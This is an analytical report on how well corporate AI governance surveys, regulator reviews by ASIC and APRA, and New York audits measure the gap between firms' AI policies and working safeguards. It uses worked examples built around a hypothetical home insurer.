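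Unauthorised agents are hard to detect because they can look like ordinary employees. Someone in the home insurer's complaints department might use her own login to connect an agent to her work email so that it can draft replies. The insurer's policy forbids this, but the email system records only that she read some messages and sent others. The true share of companies that would miss such an agent may be higher than 26 per cent, because a company that has never found one may have none or may have a detection system that doesn't work.

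In the same poll, according to EconoTimes, 91 per cent of the companies used agentic AI, and 49 per cent of those users had not tailored their governance framework to it. That is about 90 companies, or 45 per cent of the whole sample. Neely describes the 91 per cent as piloting or deploying agents, so some of the 90 may have had only a small trial. A general framework can also partly cover agents. For example, a rule that every AI system must have a named owner applies to an agent as well as to a credit-scoring model. But a framework written for models that only produce scores, and so can't spend money, is unlikely to include a payment limit.

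In a March press release, EY (2026) reported a similar pattern among senior security leaders. Virtually all of them had a framework for governing AI in cybersecurity, but only 20 per cent of organisations had optimised it and embedded it in their culture. This is a much less precise test than whether a company can detect an agent, because two security leaders with identical controls could easily disagree about whether their framework was embedded in the culture.

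Schellman, the compliance firm, asked about several stages of the work in its survey of 525 AI governance professionals in the United States. Corporate Compliance Insights' *News roundup August 14 2026* (2026) gives the results:

- 90 per cent said their organisation had allocated money for AI governance.
- 64 per cent had a documented policy on acceptable use of AI that they had communicated to employees.
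- 57 per cent had a formal AI governance policy.
- 44 per cent had documented procedures for responding to AI incidents.
- 27 per cent called their AI governance mature, operational and continuously monitored.

More organisations have funding than have documents, and more have documents than have working governance. An organisation would build these in roughly that order, so some of the gap may be a matter of time. One that got its first budget this year could hardly have a mature programme already. A single survey can't show which organisations are still making progress and which stopped once they had a policy.

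A documented procedure may not work when needed. Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, found that only one in five organisations had tested a response plan for AI failures, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. If that rate also held among Schellman's respondents, more than half of the organisations with documented procedures would never have tested them. This is only a rough indication because the samples differ.

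Several surveys have found similar shares of organisations with mature governance. The figure was 20 per cent in EY's March survey, 21 per cent for agents in Deloitte's and 27 per cent in Schellman's. Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents* cites a poll by AuditBoard, an audit software company, in which 25 per cent had fully implemented an AI governance programme, while over 80 per cent were very or extremely concerned about AI risks. About a quarter of organisations may therefore have mature governance. But the questions ranged from agents to cybersecurity to governance as a whole, and there is no obvious reason why the answers should agree. Another possible explanation is that about a quarter of managers will choose the most favourable description of their employer, whatever the subject.

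McKinsey asked firms which risks were relevant to them and which they were actively reducing. Firms most often cited inaccuracy (74 per cent) and cybersecurity (72 per cent) as relevant. For nearly every risk, fewer firms were reducing it than considered it relevant, and the gaps were especially large for intellectual property infringement and personal privacy. Some of this gap is harmless, because a firm can reasonably accept a risk that is small or expensive to reduce. That explanation is less convincing for privacy, because the people harmed by a breach are often customers who never agreed to accept the risk.

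The widest gap between policies and safeguards comes from an older study, *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Stanford and Accenture, 2024), which surveyed 1,000 organisations. It placed 9 per cent at the top level of organisational maturity and 0.8 per cent at the top level of operational maturity. Part of this difference comes from the all-or-nothing scoring of safeguards. The survey also predates most of the growth in agents, so it is a poor guide to current practice.

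### Whether AI acts without human review

Two surveys from 2026 appear to contradict each other on how much firms let AI do alone. In one, the market research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa, Asia-Pacific and Japan, all at companies with revenue above $500 million. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the results, published in November. Depending on the type of AI, between 54 and 59 per cent said the systems their teams use can act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. Pogorelec names no sponsor, but the only executive to comment in the article is the head of Avanade, an IT consultancy.

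Grant Thornton found that 95 per cent of organisations do not let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review, according to Insurance Business. The survey covered nearly 1,000 senior US leaders and was released in April 2026, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *78% of Companies Would Fail an AI Governance Audit* (2026).

Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of AI and different decisions. Vanson Bourne's categories include robotic process automation, software that follows fixed steps, such as copying invoice numbers from one system to another. Firms have run such software unattended for years, and few would want a person to approve every copy. Grant Thornton's figure covers only agents and only high-stakes decisions.

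The home insurer could truthfully give both answers, because its AI agent pays claims of up to £500 by itself but a person must approve larger ones. A claims manager could tell Vanson Bourne that the agent works without routine review, and a director could tell Grant Thornton that people review every high-stakes decision.

This depends on what the insurer considers high-stakes. A rule that looks at one decision at a time can miss a large loss that builds up from small ones. Ten thousand wrong payments of £400 would cost £4 million, but each would be too small to reach a reviewer. Insurance Business similarly qualifies the 95 per cent, noting that "exposure at moderate risk levels remains significant".

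The two surveys also differ in what they measure. Grant Thornton's figure covers what organisations permit, while Vanson Bourne's covers what managers believe their systems can do. An organisation can ban something that its software still allows. Senior leaders are more likely to know the rule, while managers who work with the system daily are more likely to know the exceptions.

EY reported in December that only 5 per cent of organisations let agents make high-stakes decisions without review. This is harder to reconcile with Grant Thornton's finding that 41 per cent let them make or approve material decisions. Some of the 41 per cent may have a person check the decision afterwards, and others may not regard every material decision as high-stakes. The surveys also differ, since EY and Oxford Economics included government leaders and published their results about eight months later.

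However, other answers to EY suggest that many organisations are comfortable letting agents act on their own. Among those with the full chain of control, 54 per cent were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33 per cent of the rest, EconoTimes reports. That is about a third of all respondents when the two groups are weighted by size. In EY's separate US poll, 85 per cent of the companies using agents said that some systems worked without real-time human involvement. Grant Thornton's 95 per cent could therefore be accurate even if agents make payments and sign contracts before anyone has looked at them.

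Pogorelec reports that 87 per cent of the managers in Vanson Bourne's survey wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The share was 90 per cent at companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion, but 70 per cent at larger ones. For these to average 87 per cent, about 85 per cent of the respondents must have worked at the smaller companies, so the overall figure is a poor guide to the largest. Governance is supposed to settle who owns a decision, but 37 per cent of respondents said that AI had made this less clear.

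### The growing number of firms with a policy

On at least one measure, firms are catching up quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24 per cent in 2024 to 11 per cent in 2025. AI-specific governance roles grew by 17 per cent in 2025, and the share of organisations that said no regulation influenced their responsible-AI work fell from 17 to 12 per cent. The drop in the share of firms without policies is better evidence of a trend than most of the figures above because it compares two rounds of one survey.

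The share of firms with a responsible-AI policy is less certain than the direction of change. Stanford HAI's figure implies that 89 per cent of firms have some responsible-AI policy, compared with 98 per cent in EY's September survey and 57 per cent in Schellman's. A survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, which Accounting Today also cites, found only 36.2 per cent. EY's respondents all worked at very large public companies, which have legal departments to write such documents. The surveys' wording also affects the results. Schellman asked about a formal AI governance policy, so an organisation that has only told its staff which chatbots they may use would probably answer no, but it might still count itself among the firms with some policy in Stanford HAI's figure.

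As more firms adopt policies, the gap between policies and safeguards can also widen. Suppose that 76 of 100 firms have a policy and 25 have working safeguards, and that a year later 89 have a policy and 30 have working safeguards. The gap has grown from 51 firms to 59, although more firms have safeguards and none has got worse. A firm that writes its first policy before it builds any safeguards adds to the gap, even if the policy is the first step towards building them.

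## Do the scores reflect what firms do, and do they predict fewer failures?

Outside examiners have found serious gaps in AI governance at many organisations, which supports the general message of the surveys. Their findings do not confirm the scores, because the surveys did not compare a firm's answers with an inspection of the same firm. The evidence that higher scores mean fewer failures is even weaker. Firms with higher scores report better results, but this may be because they are larger or because their managers describe everything more favourably.

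### Who asks and who answers

Consultancies that sell advice on AI governance benefit from findings that most firms are behind and that the firms that have caught up make more money. EY (2025) said in one press release that few executives could identify the right controls for AI risks and that companies with real-time monitoring were more likely to report higher revenue and lower costs. McKinsey also reports that maturity is low and that firms that spend heavily on AI governance have higher profits. Deloitte's *Banking on trust*, a study of global banks, links stronger governance to faster revenue growth and calls governance a "growth enabler".

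The sponsor's interest can affect the results even when the data are real, because the sponsor chooses the questions, decides how much a firm must do to count as mature, and picks the result for the headline. A strict definition of maturity, for example, classes many firms as needing help.

Executives describing their own firm's ethics are prone to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* lists this bias among its survey's limitations, along with non-response and self-selection, which mean that the firms that answer may differ from those that don't. Its recruiters used channels such as LinkedIn, offered incentives, and accepted only top executives with knowledge of responsible-AI decisions, so a firm where nobody at the top thinks about responsible AI was unlikely to be included.

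The researchers kept the answers anonymous and reversed the wording of some questions to catch people who agree with everything. These methods help against flattering answers, but they don't catch honest mistakes, such as when an executive reports that a safeguard works because nobody has told her that the software bypasses it.

Some respondents may also understate what their firm does. For example, a governance manager who wants a bigger budget has a reason to stress the gaps when answering McKinsey's survey. Self-reports probably still make most firms look better than they are, but there is no reliable figure for how much.

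### The rise from 2.0 to 2.3

McKinsey's first round surveyed more than 750 leaders and its second about 500. Two random samples of that size would give slightly different averages even if nothing had changed, because they contain different firms. This sampling error is too small to explain a rise of 0.3.

The articles do not give the spread of the firms' scores, which is needed to calculate the margin of error, but the scale from 0 to 4 limits how wide that spread can be. It is widest when half the firms score 0 and half score 4. Even then, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between the two averages would be about 0.23. With a more realistic standard deviation of 0.8, it would be about 0.09.

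This only rules out chance differences between random samples from the same population. Suppose firms with a large compliance department average 2.5 and other firms average 1.5. A sample with equal numbers of each averages 2.0. If 80 per cent of the firms in the next sample have a large compliance department, it averages 2.3, although no firm has improved. Surveying more firms would not help if the recruiters kept finding the same mix.

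Stanford HAI reports that scores rose in all four regions, so the 0.3-point increase in the second round cannot be due only to including more firms from high-scoring regions. The mix of firms within each region could still have changed, for example towards larger companies or banks.

For the first round, McKinsey originally gave the United States an average of 2.4, whereas Stanford HAI gives North America 2.1. If three-quarters of the North American firms were from the United States, the rest would have averaged only 1.2, far below Latin America's 1.8. They may have scored that low, or the two publications may have grouped or weighted the firms differently. North America's second-round average of 2.2 is a small improvement on 2.1 but would look like a decline from 2.4.

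A panel survey, which covers the same firms each year, would avoid most of these problems, but it would still depend on the same managers' opinions of their own work.

### A test of what executives know

In a summer 2025 survey, EY tested whether 975 top executives could identify the appropriate controls for five AI-related risks. All of them had some responsibility for AI and worked at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue. On average, only 12 per cent answered correctly.

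The same survey found that companies had, on average, already adopted seven of nine responsible-AI measures. Both results could be accurate, because a chief marketing officer may know that her firm has a monitoring system without knowing which risks it covers. But the surveys often ask executives whether their firm's controls are adequate, and someone who cannot match a control to a risk is poorly qualified to judge that.

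Chief risk officers did no better, at 11 per cent. The survey had 975 respondents in 10 or 11 roles, so probably about 90 were chief risk officers, too few for a one-point difference from the average to be meaningful. Their lack of a visible advantage in their own field is more worrying.

The 12 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because the press release does not give the questions, the possible answers or the marking rule. Random guessing among four options would be right 25 per cent of the time, so either the test was harder than that or many executives shared the same wrong idea. If a correct answer required ticking every suitable control and no others, a competent risk officer could easily fail. The result is good evidence that executives disagreed with EY about controls, but weaker evidence that they knew nothing about them.

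Knowing more about risk may lower a firm's score. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* found a statistically significant association between identifying more relevant risks and having lower operational maturity. Firms more exposed to regulation also scored lower on both kinds of maturity. These firms may have more safeguards to complete, but their executives may also understand the problems well enough to rate their firms more harshly. In that case, comparing their scores with those of less knowledgeable firms would be misleading.

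### What Australian regulators found

Regulators can demand documents from firms and question their answers. The most detailed review of this kind is *Beware the gap* (2024) by ASIC, which regulates the conduct of Australian financial firms. ASIC examined 23 licensed banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers. It collected data on 624 uses of AI that affected consumers and were in operation or development in December 2023, and met 12 of the firms in June 2024.

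ASIC then compared each firm's governance with how much it used AI:

| | Low governance maturity | High governance maturity |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant AI use** | 2 firms: governance lagged | 8 firms: broadly aligned |
| **Low AI use** | 9 firms: broadly aligned | 4 firms: governance led |

ASIC compared firms' governance with their use of AI. Eleven of the 23 firms had immature governance, but it lagged behind AI use in only two. The other nine used little AI and so had less to govern. An ordinary maturity survey would give all eleven a low score, which might suggest that nearly half the sample was falling behind. A low-use firm could still fall behind quickly if it bought a new system.

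ASIC was worried that firms would expand their use of AI before improving their governance. Fourteen firms planned to use more AI, and 13 of them were also planning or carrying out governance improvements, but only one appeared to have made its improvements first.

The review also shows that a truthful answer can mislead. Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a "human in the loop". For some, this meant that a person made each decision with the model's help. For others, it meant that the model referred exceptions to a person, or that someone tested it periodically. A survey would have counted all these firms as having human oversight.

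Firms' answers also depended on how the question was worded. Very few mentioned algorithmic bias when ASIC asked them to list the risks of particular systems, but more could show they had considered it when asked directly. Some had probably considered it earlier but not thought to mention it. Surveys that give managers a list of safeguards prompt them in the same way, but don't require evidence afterwards.

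One firm required staff to enter every model in a central register, but while preparing its answer to ASIC, it found that some were missing. The firm could still have truthfully reported on a questionnaire that it had a policy and a register.

Another firm used an AI model to help decide who could get credit. About ten months after launch, an internal report described the model as a "black box" and found poor governance and no proper monitoring process. The firm kept using it for several more months before switching to a simpler model, and it still planned to expand its use of AI. People who say that governance lags usually mean this kind of failure. ASIC could document it because it had access to the firm's internal reports.

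ASIC did not test whether the 624 systems treated customers correctly. Its findings are also old, from a time when generative AI made up only 5 per cent of the systems in use. The law firm Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* summarises ASIC's 2026 letter to the industry, but that letter is about preparing for cyber threats, so a new count is still needed.

In late 2025 APRA, which regulates the financial soundness of Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed a selected group of the largest ones. APRA (2026) reported that few had "operationalised governance in practice". For example, many relied on policies or on detecting breaches afterwards to control staff use of unapproved AI tools, and had no technical restrictions to prevent it. APRA, which does not sell consulting services, thus found the same gap between policies and safeguards as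 the surveys did.

APRA also found reasons to doubt firms' assessments of themselves. Boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations and summaries, and many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to examine AI. A director who reports that the firm's controls work may be repeating a supplier's claim that nobody in the firm can check.

APRA's letter does not give the number of firms examined, so readers cannot convert "few" into a percentage and compare it with the survey results. They also cannot conclude that governance worsened after ASIC's review, because APRA chose only very large firms and applied different criteria. Both regulators have an institutional interest in showing that firms need supervision, and ASIC used its review to support new mandatory rules. But their access to documents makes their findings more convincing than a manager's unverified answer.

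### Audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

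*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article for affected businesses, reports that the city department found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. If each problem belonged to a different company, the failure rate would be 3 per cent by the city's count and at least 53 per cent by the state's. The result of an outside inspection therefore depends on who carries it out, and a firm that has passed one may still be breaking the law.

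Complaints were no better as a measure of employers' behaviour. The same article reports that the department received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city, only 3 reached the right place. In a newsletter reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller explained that job applicants also often do not know that an AI tool has screened them. According to the newsletter, the department itself had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit.

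New York City accepted most of the state audit's recommendations on enforcing Local Law 144, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Better enforcement would still leave the law's effect on hiring uncertain. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), concluded that the law's flaws make it impossible for researchers to know whether it reduces or increases discrimination.

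Auditors have found similar weaknesses in how governments manage their own AI. In 2025 New York's state comptroller examined AI at four state agencies and judged central guidance and oversight "inadequate", according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. Smart Cities Dive reports that a follow-up audit in August 2026 found New York City had only partly carried out each of three recommendations from 2023, and that it still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

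In reply, the city pointed to the record number of algorithmic tools in its latest annual report, according to City & State (2026). But the city relies on its agencies to report the tools they use. A longer list could therefore mean better reporting, more use of AI, or both, and it doesn't show that the tools work.

The New York City Comptroller's *MyCity System Development* (2025) found that a city chatbot gave inaccurate information and inconsistent responses. Among these audits, it comes closest to testing whether governance prevents errors, because it examined the chatbot's answers and not only procedures. But an audit of one chatbot cannot show whether organisations with better procedures make fewer mistakes, which would require comparing many organisations.

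### Spending, profit and size

McKinsey reports that organisations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI have significantly higher maturity and are far more likely to attribute more than 5 per cent of their operating profit to AI. It concludes from this that such investment is "a key enabler of sustained value creation".

Size could explain much of this. Stanford HAI reports that 41 per cent of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more, compared with about 2 per cent of those with less than $1 billion. Spending $25 million would take about 0.08 per cent of revenue at a $30 billion firm but 2.5 per cent at a $1 billion firm, a share few could justify. Comparing high and low spenders therefore largely means comparing very large firms with smaller ones.

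Large firms may profit more from AI for reasons other than governance spending, such as having more data, more engineers and more work to automate. Suppose that half of large firms and a tenth of smaller ones gain substantial profit from AI, whatever they spend on governance. Suppose also that, among 100 firms of each size, 40 of the large firms and 10 of the smaller ones are high spenders. Then 21 of the 50 high spenders (42 per cent) gain substantial profit, compared with 39 of the other 150 firms (26 per cent). Governance spending would appear to raise profit, even though it has no effect in this example.

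Comparing firms with similar revenue would control for size. The data might allow this, since in the first round McKinsey found that firms with revenue over $10 billion were about equally likely to be at the highest and lowest levels of investment. If the high spenders among these firms had fewer failures, size would be a much less plausible explanation. The text of McKinsey's articles doesn't include this comparison.

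Timing is another problem. Stanford HAI describes the investment figures as what organisations expected to spend. If McKinsey used the same answers for its comparison, it compared past profits with future spending. The spending could not have caused those profits, but high profits could well have led firms to plan more spending, which would be reverse causation.

EY's figures for monitoring are open to the same objections. Companies with real-time monitoring were 34 per cent more likely to report revenue growth and 65 per cent more likely to report cost savings. A further problem is that the same executive described both the monitoring and the savings. If optimistic executives exaggerate both and gloomy ones don't, the two may be correlated in the survey even if they are unrelated in practice. Using audited accounts for the savings and an inspector's report for the monitoring would remove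 this problem.

Even if governance were proven to raise profits, that would not show that it prevents harm. For example, an insurer could raise its profits by refusing valid claims more efficiently, which would harm its customers.

### Clear ownership

McKinsey also found that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI score 2.6 on average, compared with 1.8 for those without an accountable function. The higher score applies particularly to firms that assign responsibility to specialist AI governance roles or to internal audit and ethics teams.

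The difference of 0.8 is large, but part of it probably comes from how the score is calculated. Governance is one of the five dimensions, and clear responsibility is a central part of it. If the dimensions have equal weight, a firm that scores 1 instead of 3 on governance because nobody is in charge loses 0.4 from its average, which would account for half the difference.

Reverse causation could explain some of the rest, since firms may create a post to oversee AI only once they have enough systems, testing staff and policies to manage. Banks may also have both higher scores and clearer ownership because financial regulators have long required them to manage risk.

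Stanford HAI found that 5 per cent of firms had no owner, or about 25 firms in a sample of 500, down from 9 per cent in the previous round. Even if naming an owner raised a firm's score by the full 0.8, this drop of 4 percentage points would have added only about 0.03 to the average, a tenth of the reported rise.

The type of owner may also matter. About 22 per cent of firms gave the main responsibility to AI governance roles or to internal audit and ethics. If these firms all average 2.6, those with another owner, such as information security or the legal department, must average about 2.2 for the overall average to be 2.3. Specialist roles might improve governance, or the firms that can afford specialists might have had better governance already. Naming an owner is still sensible and takes little effort, but a firm should not expect the appointment alone to raise its score by 0.8.

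### Why good monitoring can make a firm look worse

Ideally, a maturity score would predict how often a firm's AI causes harm. But the surveys record how many incidents the firm knows about, and that number depends on how hard it looks for them.

If better governance includes better monitoring, a firm that improves may report more incidents at first, even as the true number falls. Suppose one insurer's model wrongly refuses 100 claims a year, and its staff find and report 60 of them. A rival's model wrongly refuses 200, and its staff find and report 20. The first insurer reports three times as many mistakes as its rival, although it makes half as many.

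The surveys also disagree on how common failures are. McKinsey reports that about 8 per cent of organisations had an AI incident. In EY's survey, 99 per cent had suffered financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64 per cent had lost more than $1 million. EY surveyed only large companies and counted problems such as breaking AI regulations and missing sustainability goals, which a manager might not call an incident. Even so, the difference is twelvefold, so at least one of these figures is a poor measure of failure. EY's figure is of little use for distinguishing good governance from bad, because almost every company reported a loss.

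Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The share of firms with incidents stayed at 8 per cent while the average maturity score rose. This could mean that governance had no effect, or that it cancelled out the extra risk from wider use of AI. Among firms with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford HAI writes that the number of incidents increased, while McKinsey, describing the same survey, writes that it remained constant.

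The numbers of firms are too small to settle this. Eight per cent of 750 is 60 firms, and 8 per cent of 500 is 40, so the increase from 30 to 50 per cent is a change from about 18 firms to about 20, in different samples. The 20-point increase has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

Stanford HAI reports that 25 per cent of firms credit responsible-AI policies with reducing incidents, up from 17 per cent. Part of the increase comes from more firms having a policy, but the share also rose among firms with one, from about 22 to 28 per cent.

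These answers are hard to reconcile with the rate of incidents. If only 8 per cent of firms had an incident in either round, most of the 25 per cent probably had none to reduce, unless they were thinking of earlier years. They may have meant that their policies prevented incidents that would otherwise have happened, which might be true but is something a manager cannot observe.

Financial services is among the highest-scoring industries, yet Deloitte reports that its yearly number of AI incidents rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2025. Banks also used far more AI by 2025, and journalists paid more attention to it, so the rise doesn't show that governance causes incidents. Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions the systems made and how much effort went into finding mistakes.

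### How to find out

Most research on responsible AI in industry was not designed to measure effects. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies involving people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two included controlled experiments. Interviews with a few dozen employees can explain why a safeguard fails, but they cannot show how many errors it prevents. The review excluded studies that tested tools without involving people who work on AI in companies, so there may be relevant experiments elsewhere.

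To test whether scores predict failures, researchers could recruit 200 insurers, record each one's self-reported score, and have inspectors who haven't seen that score rate the same firm. Over the next year, independent specialists who don't know either score would re-examine a random sample of each insurer's AI decisions and count the wrong ones. A random sample would include customers who never complained and mistakes that nobody at the firm noticed.

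If firms with high scores had lower error rates than lower-scoring firms of similar size doing similar work, the scores would be useful for prediction. The study would also show whether inspectors' scores predicted errors better than managers' scores of their own firms. If the managers' scores did just as well, much of the suspicion about self-reported scores would be unjustified.

Even if higher governance scores predicted fewer errors, that would not prove that governance reduces errors, because well-run firms might have both good governance and good AI. Researchers would need an experiment to test this. They could take claims departments that already use AI and randomly choose which get a package of safeguards this year and which get it next year. The package could include a named owner, monthly error tests and a working stop control. Specialists would again check a random sample of decisions,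 without knowing which departments had the safeguards.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 4 per cent of decisions are wrong, specialists check 300 decisions per department, and departments' underlying error rates typically differ from the average by 1.4 percentage points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 4 to 2 per cent, researchers would need about 13 departments in each group. For the same chance of detecting a fall to 3 per cent, they would need about 50 in each group, or 30,000 checked decisions in total.

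That is expensive, but some firms in these surveys already expect to spend more than $50 million on responsible AI. Access would be harder to get than money, since few insurers would volunteer to let outsiders count their wrong refusals. A regulator with ASIC's power to demand information could help, especially if it agreed not to publish individual firms' results.

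## Why does governance fall behind?

Managers who answer surveys mostly blame a lack of knowledge and money. In studies of the people who build AI systems, the explanation is more often that the firm puts launching the product first and responsible-AI work gets whatever time is left. Low priority is probably the better explanation, because it also helps explain the lack of training and money. Some delay is reasonable, however, and there is little evidence on how much harm any further delay causes.

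### Skills and money

In the survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, the most common obstacle to responsible AI was a gap in knowledge and training, named by 59 per cent of respondents, up from 51 per cent a year earlier. Budget or resource constraints came second at 48 per cent, ahead of regulatory uncertainty (41 per cent) and technical limitations (38 per cent).

The increase may reflect skill gaps that firms already had but hadn't noticed. More firms adopted responsible-AI policies over the same period, and a firm often finds out what its staff can't do when it first asks them to do it. A home insurer that has never tested its claims model for unfair treatment would have no reason to notice that nobody there knows how.

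There is still a real shortage of expertise. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, more than 120 found that even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lacked the expertise for it. For example, many users of fairness-testing software don't understand how its measures differ. Suppose the insurer's model handles 100 claims from older customers, 80 of them valid, and 100 from younger customers, 50 of them valid. It approves 72 valid claims from the older group and 45 from the younger group, and no invalid ones. One common measure compares approval rates, which are 72 and 45 per cent, so the model looks unfair. Another compares the share of valid claims approved, which is 90 per cent for both groups, so the model looks fair.

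An analyst who doesn't understand the difference can't tell the insurer which result matters. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model.

Lack of money is less convincing as a separate cause, at least in large firms. In an EY poll of technology executives, 95 per cent expected their company to spend more on AI in the coming year. A company that is raising its AI budget but not funding tests of its models has chosen to spend the money on other things. Lack of money is a more plausible cause in start-ups. Deng and colleagues found that they struggle more than large technology companies to support this work.

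Only 14 per cent of respondents in the Stanford HAI survey blamed a lack of executive support, but those respondents were business leaders. AuditBoard, the audit software company, attributes the gap to leadership and culture rather than technology, according to Accounting Today's *For AI governance, execution lags far behind ambition*. Grant Thornton found that three in four boards had approved major AI investments, while 48 per cent had not set expectations for AI governance. At least 23 per cent of boards must therefore have approved the spending without setting expectations.

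### Pressure to launch

EY's early 2026 poll covered 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Of these, 85 per cent said their company put speed to market and iterative innovation first and managed regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolved. The other 15 per cent prioritised "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment".

Every respondent gave one of those two answers, so EY seems to have offered no middle option. A company that tests every model for a month and then launches it with a few questions still open would have to choose speed. The 85 per cent figure shows which answer technology companies prefer when they have to choose, but not how many of them skip their tests.

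The same executives reported that 52 per cent of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. This is closer to describing practice, although executives can only guess at projects that nobody told them about. If companies have similar numbers of projects, some of the unapproved ones must be at companies with an approval process, because 70 per cent said they managed approvals centrally. Even if every project at the other 30 per cent ran without approval, about 31 per cent of projects at the centralised companies would also have to be unapproved to reach 52 per cent overall.

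Stopping a project can also be difficult. Half the executives said their governance or ethics leaders could, on their own, halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project that failed the company's safety and ethical standards. Another 42 per cent said this required the board or the chief executive. An employee who finds a fault two days before a launch may well decide not to take it to that level.

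EY's September 2026 survey of large US public companies provides the clearest sign that speed displaces controls. Neely reports that 47 per cent of respondents acknowledged that their company had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, gives the same figure for decision-makers who know that their organisation has bypassed its processes to deploy AI faster. This is better evidence than a stated priority because respondents reported what had happened and why. But the figure does not distinguish a company that skipped one review in three years from one that skips them every month, and some respondents may not have heard about the reviews their colleagues skipped.

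It is less clear that governance slows firms down overall. EconoTimes reports a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, in which 96 per cent of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. In the Stanford HAI survey, 16 per cent said responsible-AI policies had lengthened their time to market, and 19 per cent said the policies had shortened it. Both surveys could be right, because governance can delay one project without slowing the firm overall.

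A project manager can gain from skipping a review even when the firm does not. She meets her deadline, and the complaints department or customers deal with any fault later. This may be why governance gets bypassed at firms whose leaders sincerely support it. In another survey, EY found senior leaders willing to accept slower roll-outs to protect their data and govern autonomous systems. Caution does restrain some firms. Stanford HAI found that 62 per cent of its respondents saw security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to fully scaling AI agents, far more than named any other obstacle.

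### Who answers for a bought-in model

Many firms use AI models that another company developed, which gives them someone else to hold responsible. In the 2024 survey for *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, 88 per cent of respondents held the model's developer responsible for the risks of generative AI. More recently, IBM found that UK businesses were split over who is responsible for AI (Moore, 2026, *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*).

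Suppose the home insurer buys the model that reads its claims. The developer can test how accurately the model reads documents in general, and only the developer can change how it was trained. But the developer doesn't know that this insurer's customers write the day before the month, or that the claims software sends out refusals at midnight. The insurer still has to:

- test the model on its own claims;
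- decide which refusals a person must check;
- limit what the model can do in its systems, and keep logs;
- track the error rate, and test again whenever the developer updates the model;
- hear appeals and repair wrong decisions.

If the insurer thinks all this is the developer's job, nobody does it.

The insurer has some grounds for complaint, because it can't properly assess a model it knows little about. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of how much AI companies disclose about their models fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps on training data and effects after release. The developer may lack the customer data needed to check the model for bias in use. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier study that calls this an "accountability horizon", meaning each company in the supply chain can see only part of what the others did.

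Some firms are more confident about third-party AI than their checks justify. Accounting Today reports that in AuditBoard's survey, 92 per cent were confident in their visibility into third-party AI use, but only 67 per cent carried out formal, AI-specific assessments of third-party risk. At least a quarter were therefore confident without such an assessment.

None of this proves that disputed responsibility causes much of the lag. An executive can believe that developers should be responsible for their models and still test every model she buys. The 88 per cent figure would be stronger evidence if the firms that held this view had fewer safeguards than other firms.

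### How the work gets done

Deng and colleagues looked for studies that show what surveys of executives can't, such as what happens when a data scientist receives a responsible-AI form a week before a deadline. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases and journals, followed citations in both directions, and read all the papers themselves. The papers they collected date from 2019 to August 2025.

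Responsible-AI practice has improved considerably. In the early studies, fairness testing often depended on one motivated employee, and many developers had never considered whether fairness applied to their work. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, regular tests and standard documents. Even so, more than 120 of the 161 papers reviewed report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible-AI teams often have to work to the product team's timetable, so they check for bias only superficially. Staff report that they win support from leaders by pointing to current or expected regulation, which suggests that some firms can find the resources when they have a strong enough reason.

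Counting papers shows how common a complaint is in the literature, not how much delay it causes. Only 9 of the papers included participants from Asia. Most of the papers examined older kinds of AI, so their findings may not hold for firms that use agents. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI also tend to care about it, and they have an incentive to say their employer doesn't support them enough.

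Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied people who didn't care about responsible AI. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation, and interviewed two members of its governance team and three data scientists. The governance team had written templates, run training and coached people individually, but responsible AI came up only once in the project meetings, in passing. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design template, and another team filled in its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately said the project had none.

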